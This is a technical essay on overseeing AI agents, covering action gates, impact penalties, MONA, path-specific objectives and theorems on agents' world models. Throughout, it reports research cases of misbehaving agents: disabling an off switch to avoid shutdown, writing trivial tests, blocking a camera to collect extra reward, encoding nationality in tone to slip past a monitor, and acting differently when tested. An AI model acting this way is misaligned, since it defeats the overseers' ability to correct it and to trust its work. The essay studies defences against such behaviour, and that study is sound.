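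Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with older models in January, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They let nine models simulate actions before taking them in games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate predictions couldn't explain the results.

GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of these tasks and one small Qwen model in 7%, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost all of them. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it and most of the other models seldom did. Access to the exact simulator raised average success by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It made no difference for one model and lowered success for the other six, with the largest drop, eight points, for Llama-4-Maverick.

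Requiring every agent to simulate first made the results even worse. Qian and colleagues found that agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulator's output. Some simulated only the action they already favoured and took a plausible result as confirmation. Runs with more simulator calls were less successful, though agents may also have run more simulations on harder tasks. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should instead simulate several alternatives and compare them.

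### What an evaluation of a gate must measure

Suppose an agent proposes 100 database changes, 10 of which would cause an outage. The table compares four invented gates.

| Gate | Changes that run | Outages | Harmless changes that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Blocks 20 at random | 80 | 8 | 72 of 90 |
| Blocks 20 based on forecasts, 8 of them harmful | 80 | 2 | 78 of 90 |
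| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

A gate that blocks everything would score best on outages alone, so an evaluation has to report completed work alongside harm. It should also include a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random. In this example, the forecast-based gate reduces outages from ten to two, but random blocking would reduce them to eight, so the forecasts account for six of the eight prevented outages. Zhao and colleagues' inverted forecasts serve a similar purpose, but they also change how many actions the gate blocks.

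Early warnings also need to be judged alongside false alarms, because a guard that stopped every run at the first step would have the best possible record for timing. In Lin and colleagues' tests on SafetyDrift, the guard GuardAgent intervened before the first hazardous step in 87.1% of unsafe runs, but it also raised false alarms on 66.7% of safe runs.

Evaluations should measure the whole run, including what the agent does after the gate rejects an action. Single-action results would have missed the power strip failure, where the gate's first decision was right. Evaluations should also report recall and false alarms separately for each forecast horizon, because good results one action ahead don't carry over to six actions ahead. If a migration may cause an outage within a week, the evaluation must last at least a week.

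Whether a gate appears to help can depend on how unclear outcomes are counted. In the household tasks, the gate lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's confirmed safe success from 27.5% to 26.0% of all runs. When runs in which nobody could tell whether the agent had succeeded safely are excluded, the rate rises from 29.4% to 31.6%. An evaluation should report both rates and repeat each setup often enough to show how much the scores vary by chance.

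Blocking an action also has effects. SafePred and SeerGuard predict what will happen if the action runs, but not if it doesn't. For a heavily loaded database in the migration log, postponing a migration carries half the outage risk of running it, so blocking the migration prevents only half the outages that a forecast for migrating alone would suggest. Measuring this difference requires outcome data for blocked actions as well as approved ones.

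A gate in everyday use doesn't show how often it blocks harmless work, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. The overseer can try some blocked actions in a sandbox, which reveals immediate effects but few delayed ones. The overseer can also release a small random share of low-stakes blocked actions, such as low-risk migrations, and observe the outcomes.

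## Training agents to limit effects that nobody has modelled

A gate can block a harmful action only after an agent proposes it, but developers can also try to train agents to propose fewer harmful actions. Penalising each harmful effect separately would require a complete list in advance, and few developers would think to include "breaks a rule that the billing service depends on". Three kinds of training objective need no such list. Impact penalties discourage large changes of any kind. Approval training, in the version called MONA, rewards an agent for actions that an overseer expects to turn out well. Path-specific objectives give no credit for reward that an agent gains by influencing a chosen variable, such as a user's preferences.

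### Penalties for large changes

If an agent has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest route, a reward for speed encourages it to break the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The penalty measures how much the world after the action differs from a baseline, such as the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

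One simple penalty depends only on whether the agent could still restore the baseline. Every irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by considering all possible states of the world. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is in that state, decreases with the number of steps needed to reach it, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, so it grows with the damage.

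Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, considers goals instead of states. Krakovna and colleagues write it as an average over n goals other than the task:

penalty = (1/n) × Σ |Vᵢ(after the action) − Vᵢ(after doing nothing)|

Here Vᵢ is the most reward the agent could still get if it pursued goal i from then on. Suppose two other goals have values of 0.9 and 0.8 after the agent does nothing, and 0.9 and 0.2 after it acts. The penalty is the average change, (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3. Turner and colleagues instead divide the total change by the total value after doing nothing, which gives 0.6 / 1.7, or about 0.35.

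The designer doesn't have to include the goals that people care about. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random and found that five were enough in their tests. Their explanation is that harm such as damage to a useful machine interferes with many goals at once, so it will probably affect some of the random ones.

The formula also penalises gains in what the agent can achieve. If an agent will be shut down unless it acts, avoiding shutdown is such a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains can also hinder beneficial changes.

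In the migration example, one of the other goals might be to get through the week without an outage, and its value would be the probability of success. For a heavily loaded database, this probability is 0.80 after postponing and 0.60 after migrating, a change of 0.20. For a lightly loaded one, it is 0.98 after postponing and 0.95 after migrating, a change of 0.03. The penalty would therefore discourage the riskier migrations even if nobody had written a rule about load.

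It would do so only if the agent had estimated these values correctly. An agent that learned them from the log without data on load would get 0.836 for postponing and 0.88 for migrating. The estimated change would be 0.044, while the true average change is 0.115, and the formula would not show that the estimate has the wrong sign. With an impact penalty, the designer doesn't have to say which effects are bad, but someone or something still has to predict them.

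### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives.

| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | The agent may prevent other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison can miss delayed effects |

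Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated these problems in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it interferes. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. A database agent with this baseline might block updates made by others.

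In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as a change because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction removes the reason to do this because it penalises each action only once.

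Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction in five gridworlds, and it produced the best outcome in all of them. Each variant that changed one design choice failed at least one test. Relative reachability failed two tests, but they ran it with the older inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expected it to pass with the design choices they used for attainable utility preservation.

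Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it also discourages the steering that prevents the crash. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to define such a default for each kind of task.

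### Delayed effects

Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing from then on, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent receives no penalty for it at any step.

The remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing more, once from the situation after its action and once from the baseline, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only other goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point per step, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch then. A one-step comparison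 therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch. If the agent keeps doing nothing after waiting, it is shut down and gets no more points, so the longer comparison gives a penalty of 250.

Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single point, up to nine steps into the episode. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. Both gave their agents perfect simulators. Penalising a migration for an outage a week later would require a simulator that includes that week's traffic and the services that depend on the table. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every state with every other, which is impractical outside gridworlds.

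### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents that use office tools cause side effects nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. The rate of unauthorised actions also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed their tasks about equally often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to its side effects.

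These results measure the problem but don't test a remedy. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on whether language-model agents understand their actions has mostly produced evaluations and external guards that check actions. The paper tries training instead. None of its trained variants learned to ask for clarification on new tasks with an ambiguous contact.

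Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models, but apply the penalty when the agent acts, not in training. They replace the values of other goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

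agent's own score − λ × penalty

The weight λ rises after a violation and falls after a step without one. With a target of 15%, for example, it rose by 0.085 after a single violation and fell by 0.015 after a clean step, so it stays level on average when 15% of steps contain a violation.

They tested this on a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

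| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the action with the fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about two fifths without lowering reward, while the strictest one eliminated most of the agent's gain in reward over always playing safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced the violation counts, so they depend on that model's judgement.

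This version is less general than the original idea, because someone chose the five ethical dimensions and the agent gets no penalty for an effect that changes none of the scores. The weight also rises only after something has gone wrong, so Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for preventing extremely rare catastrophes. A company that can't tolerate a single long outage would need another safeguard.

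### Approval by an overseer who looks ahead

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is the training method that removes an agent's incentive to control anything beyond the current step. Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to choose each action for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

Because the approval reflects an action's expected future usefulness, the agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer considers each step useful when the agent takes it.

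In the test-writing experiment, for example, the agent writes both the tests and the program. Suppose, using invented scores, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the program will earn 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds up the rewards for both steps, so it favours trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA scores the tests before the agent writes the program, so both kinds earn 0.9, and a little approval for thoroughness would make training favour the thorough tests.

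Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment ten times for each method, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests per problem, and the reward for tests ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training led to higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for learning. They believe this prompt affected the training in subtle ways.

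In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor almost never objected. When the experimenters changed the nationality in each application but kept the correct answer the same, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change had little effect on the model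 trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a gridworld to study longer plans. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it records this, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original experiment's released data that an agent with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

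### When the overseer's foresight is poor

The 99.9% figure comes from an overseer with perfect foresight, whose approval the experimenters calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do the task reliably, and longer horizons made it more likely to learn to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. A developer who doesn't know the right behaviour in advance would have trouble finding that horizon, because an agent that blocks the camera also earns high rewards.

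Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two learned classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. Approval was the difference between the two. In the best run with these classifiers, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain the low rate. The agent seldom completed the task at all, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that this overseer prevents it.

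Approval should depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on its observed results, even if showing the overseer those results seems like a way to improve its foresight. Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second model that didn't change during training. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this influenced the second model.

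Better forecasters can cause the same problem. If approval came from a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and raise the approval for cheating. Farquhar and colleagues say the safest approval comes from an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This approval is also the most restrictive, because it excludes plans that the overseer could recognise as good but couldn't carry out.

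MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that contains the expected answer to each test. MONA may also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

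### Removing the reward that flows through one variable

Sometimes a designer knows that an agent should not exploit a variable but doesn't know what value the variable should have. For example, people may not want a recommender system to manipulate its users' tastes, but few would want to specify what those tastes should be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a variable "delicate" in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberately influencing it can easily do harm.

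Their method scores an action by the reward it would earn if the delicate variable developed as it would under a default action. This cuts the paths from the action to that variable in the causal graph, so the agent has no incentive to control it. The action can still earn reward along every other path.

In the simplest example, an agent is fetching an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream will have partly melted. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

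The method requires more causal knowledge than the other two. The designer needs a causal graph, must decide which variables are delicate, and must be able to observe them at least partly. The designer also has to estimate how those variables would have developed by default. The estimate could come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule about how the variable usually changes, or from assuming that it stays the same. The proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions takes the last approach.

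When decisions span more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the path-specific score. An intermediate variable, such as how often a user visits, may affect both the reward and the user's later preferences. The reward must then be calculated from the number of visits after the actual action, and the preferences from the number there would have been after the default action, but we can observe only one of these in any real case. A simulator can calculate both, but without one we have to add assumptions. A poor estimate may make the agent worse at its task, but it still removes the incentive to influence the user's preferences as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does.

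Removing an agent's incentive to change a variable doesn't keep the variable from changing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and it did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones cause more because they repeatedly show users the same topics.

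The method is therefore safe only if the variable is unlikely to change for the worse by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to accidental change, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to be radicalising, an agent trained only to interest the user will still radicalise them.

Cutting a path can also remove the whole reward. In the status report example, the report affects the score only through the overseer's belief. If the designer treats that belief as delicate, every report earns the same score and the agent learns nothing about how to write one. The designer would have to add another path, such as the comparison with an automatic log.

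### What each method needs and what it leaves uncontrolled

| Method | What people must know | Who or what foresees the effects | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | A sensible default action and a set of other goals | The agent's own model or value estimates | Effects the model misses, and harm that the task reward outweighs |
| MONA | Enough to judge an action before seeing its results | The overseer | Harm the overseer doesn't foresee, and single actions that mislead the overseer |
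| Path-specific objective | The causal graph, the delicate variables and their default development | The designer, who decides which paths to cut | Accidental changes to the delicate variables, and harm through any other path |

In the earlier example, a migration silently drops a rule that other services depend on, causing an outage. The agent gains nothing from the outage, so a path-specific objective has no incentive to remove. MONA would discourage the migration only if the overseer recognised the danger when deciding whether to approve it. An impact penalty could discourage it without anyone having thought of that rule, but only if the agent's model predicted that other services would fail.

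The comparison changes if the agent can raise its score by tampering with the log that measures outages. A path-specific objective can remove the incentive to tamper if the designer has marked the log as delicate. MONA removes the incentive to tamper for rewards in later steps, even if nobody has thought of the log, but not for a reward in the same step. An impact penalty may be too small to deter tampering, because altering a few lines in a log barely affects what the agent could achieve on most other goals.

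## How much of the world a competent agent must model

An impact penalty can discourage an outage only if the agent's own model predicts it. An agent may contain such a model even if nobody built one into it, since it would be hard to choose well in many situations without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a rule that always takes the same action would count as a model under Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, though people often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Newer theorems link an agent's choices to its model more precisely. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved the three main ones, and researchers elsewhere have extended two of them.

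### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that still makes good decisions after someone intervenes in its environment. The intervention might set a variable to a fixed value, shift all its values in the same way, or pick at random among several such changes. If the agent has no regret, meaning it gets the highest possible expected utility under every such intervention, its choices almost always determine the causal graph of all the variables that influence utility and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

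The proof relies on finding the threshold at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent predicts whether a database will have an outage in the coming week, and earns one point for each correct prediction. The outage rate is 20% under heavy load and 2% under light load. An overseer tells the agent that someone will impose heavy load with probability q, and will otherwise shut the database down on purpose. The chance of no outage is then 0.8 × q, so the agent should start predicting "no outage" once q exceeds 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. An overseer who sees the prediction switch there can work out the 20% outage rate without any record of past outages. If the overseer substitutes light load, the agent should switch at 0.5 / 0.98, or about 51%. Because the two thresholds differ, the overseer can also infer that load influences outages.

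If the agent has some regret, the switch may come a little early or late. With regret of up to 0.05 points per prediction, it could come anywhere from 59% to 66% under heavy load, which implies an outage rate between 15.8% and 23.8%. With regret of more than about 0.10, the possible rates for heavy and light load overlap, so the overseer could miss the effect of load entirely. Richens and Everitt prove that errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to regret while regret is small, and that the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

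Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so he or she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well on such a ward would need similar knowledge.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect anything else the utility depends on. This holds for predicting an outage, since the prediction neither causes nor prevents one, but not for migrating a database. The theorem therefore leaves out downstream effects, which an overseer of an acting system most needs to know about. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that the assumption restricts the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the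 assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, even when their actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes a method for recovering the model. In that version, the user must already know the probabilities of the decision's direct effects.

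Suppose migrations lengthen the queue of waiting queries, and long queues cause outages. The overseer would have to supply the probability of each queue length after a migration. The overseer could then infer from the agent's choices how likely an outage is at each queue length. This approach might suit an overseer who can measure immediate effects in a sandbox but can't wait for the later ones. However, the overseer would also have to list every relevant variable and know exactly what the agent is trying to maximise, and the agent would have to choose optimally under every possible change.

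### Agents that reach goals with many steps

Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state A, then take action B", and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent has to complete only one of them. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% must succeed at least 72% of the time.

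A competent agent's choices provably determine an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The proof uses goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose an agent has to migrate a heavily loaded test database ten times, restoring it after each attempt, and each migration has a 40% chance of causing an outage. For some number r, the agent can aim for "at most r outages" or "more than r outages", and its first action shows which it has chosen.

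| r | Chance of at most r outages | Chance of more than r outages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 62% | More than 3 |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | At most 4 |

An optimal agent switches between r = 3 and r = 4, which tells an observer that the outage risk lies between about 36% and 45%. More migrations per goal would narrow this range. A less reliable agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which widens it. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ is limited by

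|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 10%, the bound gives these results:

| True probability of the event | Largest possible error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 points | 0.15 times |
| 10% | 4.5 points | 0.45 times |
| 1% | 1.5 points | 1.5 times |
| 0.1% | 0.47 points | 4.7 times |

The agent must estimate the probability of common events fairly well, but it need not model rare disasters. If a migration has a 0.1% chance of destroying data, an agent whose choices imply that this never happens is off by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the error limit. To reduce the largest possible error to 0.1 percentage points, the agent would have to handle goals with about 2,200 sub-goals.

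Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a 90% failure rate, as defined here, is subject to the same limits as the one in the table if its goals have depth 901. Agents that are optimal only for immediate results need no such model, because they have to know which action is most likely to produce the result, but not how likely it is. For example, an agent that postpones a migration to avoid an immediate outage is right if the risk is 20% when postponing and 40% when migrating, and also if the risks are 1% and 2%. An overseer therefore can't count on finding a model of later consequences in an agent trained for one step at a time, as in MONA.

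Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to its model. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it shrank at the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method can work even when the agent fails at some goals, at least in a small environment.

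The extracted model contains less information than a causal graph. If load and queue length change in the same step, the probabilities of the next state don't determine which causes the other. An agent can therefore be competent at many goals in today's system without the causal knowledge it would need if someone changed how the system works.

The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay constant and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The method relies on returning to the same state repeatedly, so the theorem doesn't cover permanent losses, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

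### Randomness, hidden information and memory

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and can observe the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions if the agent's failure rate is below 50%. At 50%, an agent could choose between the two alternatives in every goal by tossing a coin, and its choices would contain no information about the environment.

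The guarantee for agents that randomise is weaker. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the largest possible error is about 12 percentage points for a 50% event and 3.7 percentage points for a 0.1% event. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, the proof can use simpler goals, each with only two possible sequences instead of the very large number that the original proof combines in a single goal.

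Even an agent that can't tell any two states apart must contain a model of them. Cifuentes explains this by the goals in the proof, which refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. After the first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to reach the right state. The only judgement it has to make is which of the two alternatives is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing useful could be optimal without a model. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if delays were penalized, because moving at random would then count against the agent. This is a serious gap, since most real work has deadlines.

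These theorems are also limited because they treat the agent as a function of a stated goal or a stated change. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must infer from experience which environment they are in. Suppose two databases look identical when the agent decides whether to migrate them, but the billing service reads a table in only one. The agent should postpone migrating that database and migrate the other. If a wrong choice reduces utility by 20 units and the agent loses at most 2 on average, it must choose correctly at least 90% of the time in each case. The distributions of its memory contents in the two cases must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

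A single remembered fact about billing would be enough for this, so the agent's memory need not contain a model of what billing does. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can approximately decode the effects of actions from an agent's memory if that memory also holds enough information to evaluate a range of extra goals, each testing a prediction about the next step. An overseer who inspects an agent's memory might therefore learn that it distinguishes two situations but not what the agent expects to happen in either.

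### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

An overseer usually tests an agent in one setting and then has to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how far the test results constrain that prediction in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original setting. The overseer sees the results of every decision in that setting but can't see the model.

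In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients already had.

| Share of original patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Had this blood pressure, and treatment worked | 20% | 40% |
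| Had this blood pressure, and treatment failed | 20% | 0% |
| Had a different blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| Possible success rate with blood pressure fixed | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The data don't show how the 60% with a different blood pressure would have responded if someone had changed it. The last row allows for every possible response, as with the no-assumption bounds on the effect of a migration. B could be up to 80 points better than A or up to 40 points worse, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit the original data exactly. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, so an AI with that model would choose B. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%, so an AI with that model would choose A.

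The prediction is easier if the new setting resembles what the agent has already encountered. Suppose 90% of the original patients had the relevant blood pressure, and among them B worked for 70% and A for 30%. If everyone's blood pressure were fixed at that level, B would work for at least 63% and A for at most 37%, so the observer could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues also show that observations from several settings, or knowledge of part of the causal graph, can narrow the range.

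The range of possible differences between A and B widens if the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the original setting. If the error could be as large as 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, B could be anywhere from 55 points worse than A to 88 points better. The range also widens if the AI pursues something that usually, but not always, goes along with patients' health. If all anyone knows is that something about blood pressure will work differently, no amount of data on past behaviour can rule out any decision.

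Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be determined from its behaviour, even in the original setting. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decision would have had the same result for a person of a different race or gender. The AI's behaviour is always compatible both with believing that the result would have been the same and with believing that it would have been very different.

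These limits don't contradict the theorem about changed conditions, because Richens and Everitt recover a model from choices under a very large set of interventions, while Bellot and colleagues start from choices in one setting or a few. A long record of good behaviour under normal load therefore gives an overseer weaker evidence about behaviour under heavy load than a short test that deliberately imposes it.

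### Whether an overseer could query an agent's model

Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a model of the environment from an agent that knows more about it than the overseers do. They would need to see only the agent's choices, so the method could work for a commercial system whose internals are secret. It also wouldn't depend on the agent's account of what it expects.

The number of queries would be a problem in any realistic system. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. Estimating them all would take about 100,000 queries if each goal involved 50 trials and the overseer tried every possible switching point. A system described by just 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million states. Ceriscioli lists scalable methods with theoretical guarantees as future work.

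The overseer would also have to know the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Working out how well the best possible agent would do normally requires a model of the environment, which the overseer lacks. An agent that chose differently when it recognised a test would also break the assumption, and the extracted model would be wrong.

Learning what an agent believes may be more practical than learning what is true. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is inaccurate. An overseer could then check whether the agent expects a migration to cause an outage, and compare that expectation with other forecasts. Ceriscioli suggests finding out which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate. For either purpose, the overseer could ask about a few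 important outcomes instead of reconstructing the whole model. The answers would be least reliable for rare disasters, because an agent can be highly competent without representing them accurately.

### Why an overseer can do with less

An overseer does not necessarily need a model as complete as the agent's. The theorems concern agents that must do well at every goal in a large class, or after every change in a large set. An overseer deciding on one migration has a much narrower task. If postponing is acceptable, the overseer may only need to know that migrating is riskier than postponing, or that its risk exceeds a limit. The overseer can establish either without knowing the probability of every next state.

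Even the agents in the theorems don't need a full causal model. The model that Richens and Everitt recover has a graph and probabilities, but it doesn't specify how chance factors determine each outcome, so an auditor can't use it to answer counterfactual questions.

The theorems show that someone could calculate the probabilities from an agent's choices, but they don't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An overseer who relies on an impact penalty needs more than this, because the agent must use its predictions to calculate the penalty.

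## Late effects, unforeseen effects and forecasts that change outcomes

Even good forecasts can mislead an overseer who uses them to choose among actions or announces them to people who then react. Some effects arrive long after the decision, and some are unforeseen.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose an agent proposes 20 ways to carry out a migration, each with a 10% risk of causing an outage. Its forecasts of that risk are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 forecasts will then average about 4.4%. An overseer who always picks the option with the lowest forecast will see more than twice as many outages as predicted.

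Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Choosing the option with the best estimate favours options that have been overestimated, so the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. The shortfall grows with the number of options. According to the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, it averages about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three equally good options, and about two with 30. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives an average shortfall of 0.54 and a 73% chance of picking the best option. If the values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

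A gate that lets the agent try again has the same weakness. With the errors above, an action with a 10% risk has about a 5% chance of getting a forecast below a 5% ceiling. If the agent can submit 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

The remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the average before using it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, uses this formula for the measured gains from its changes:

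corrected forecast = average + b × (forecast − average), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

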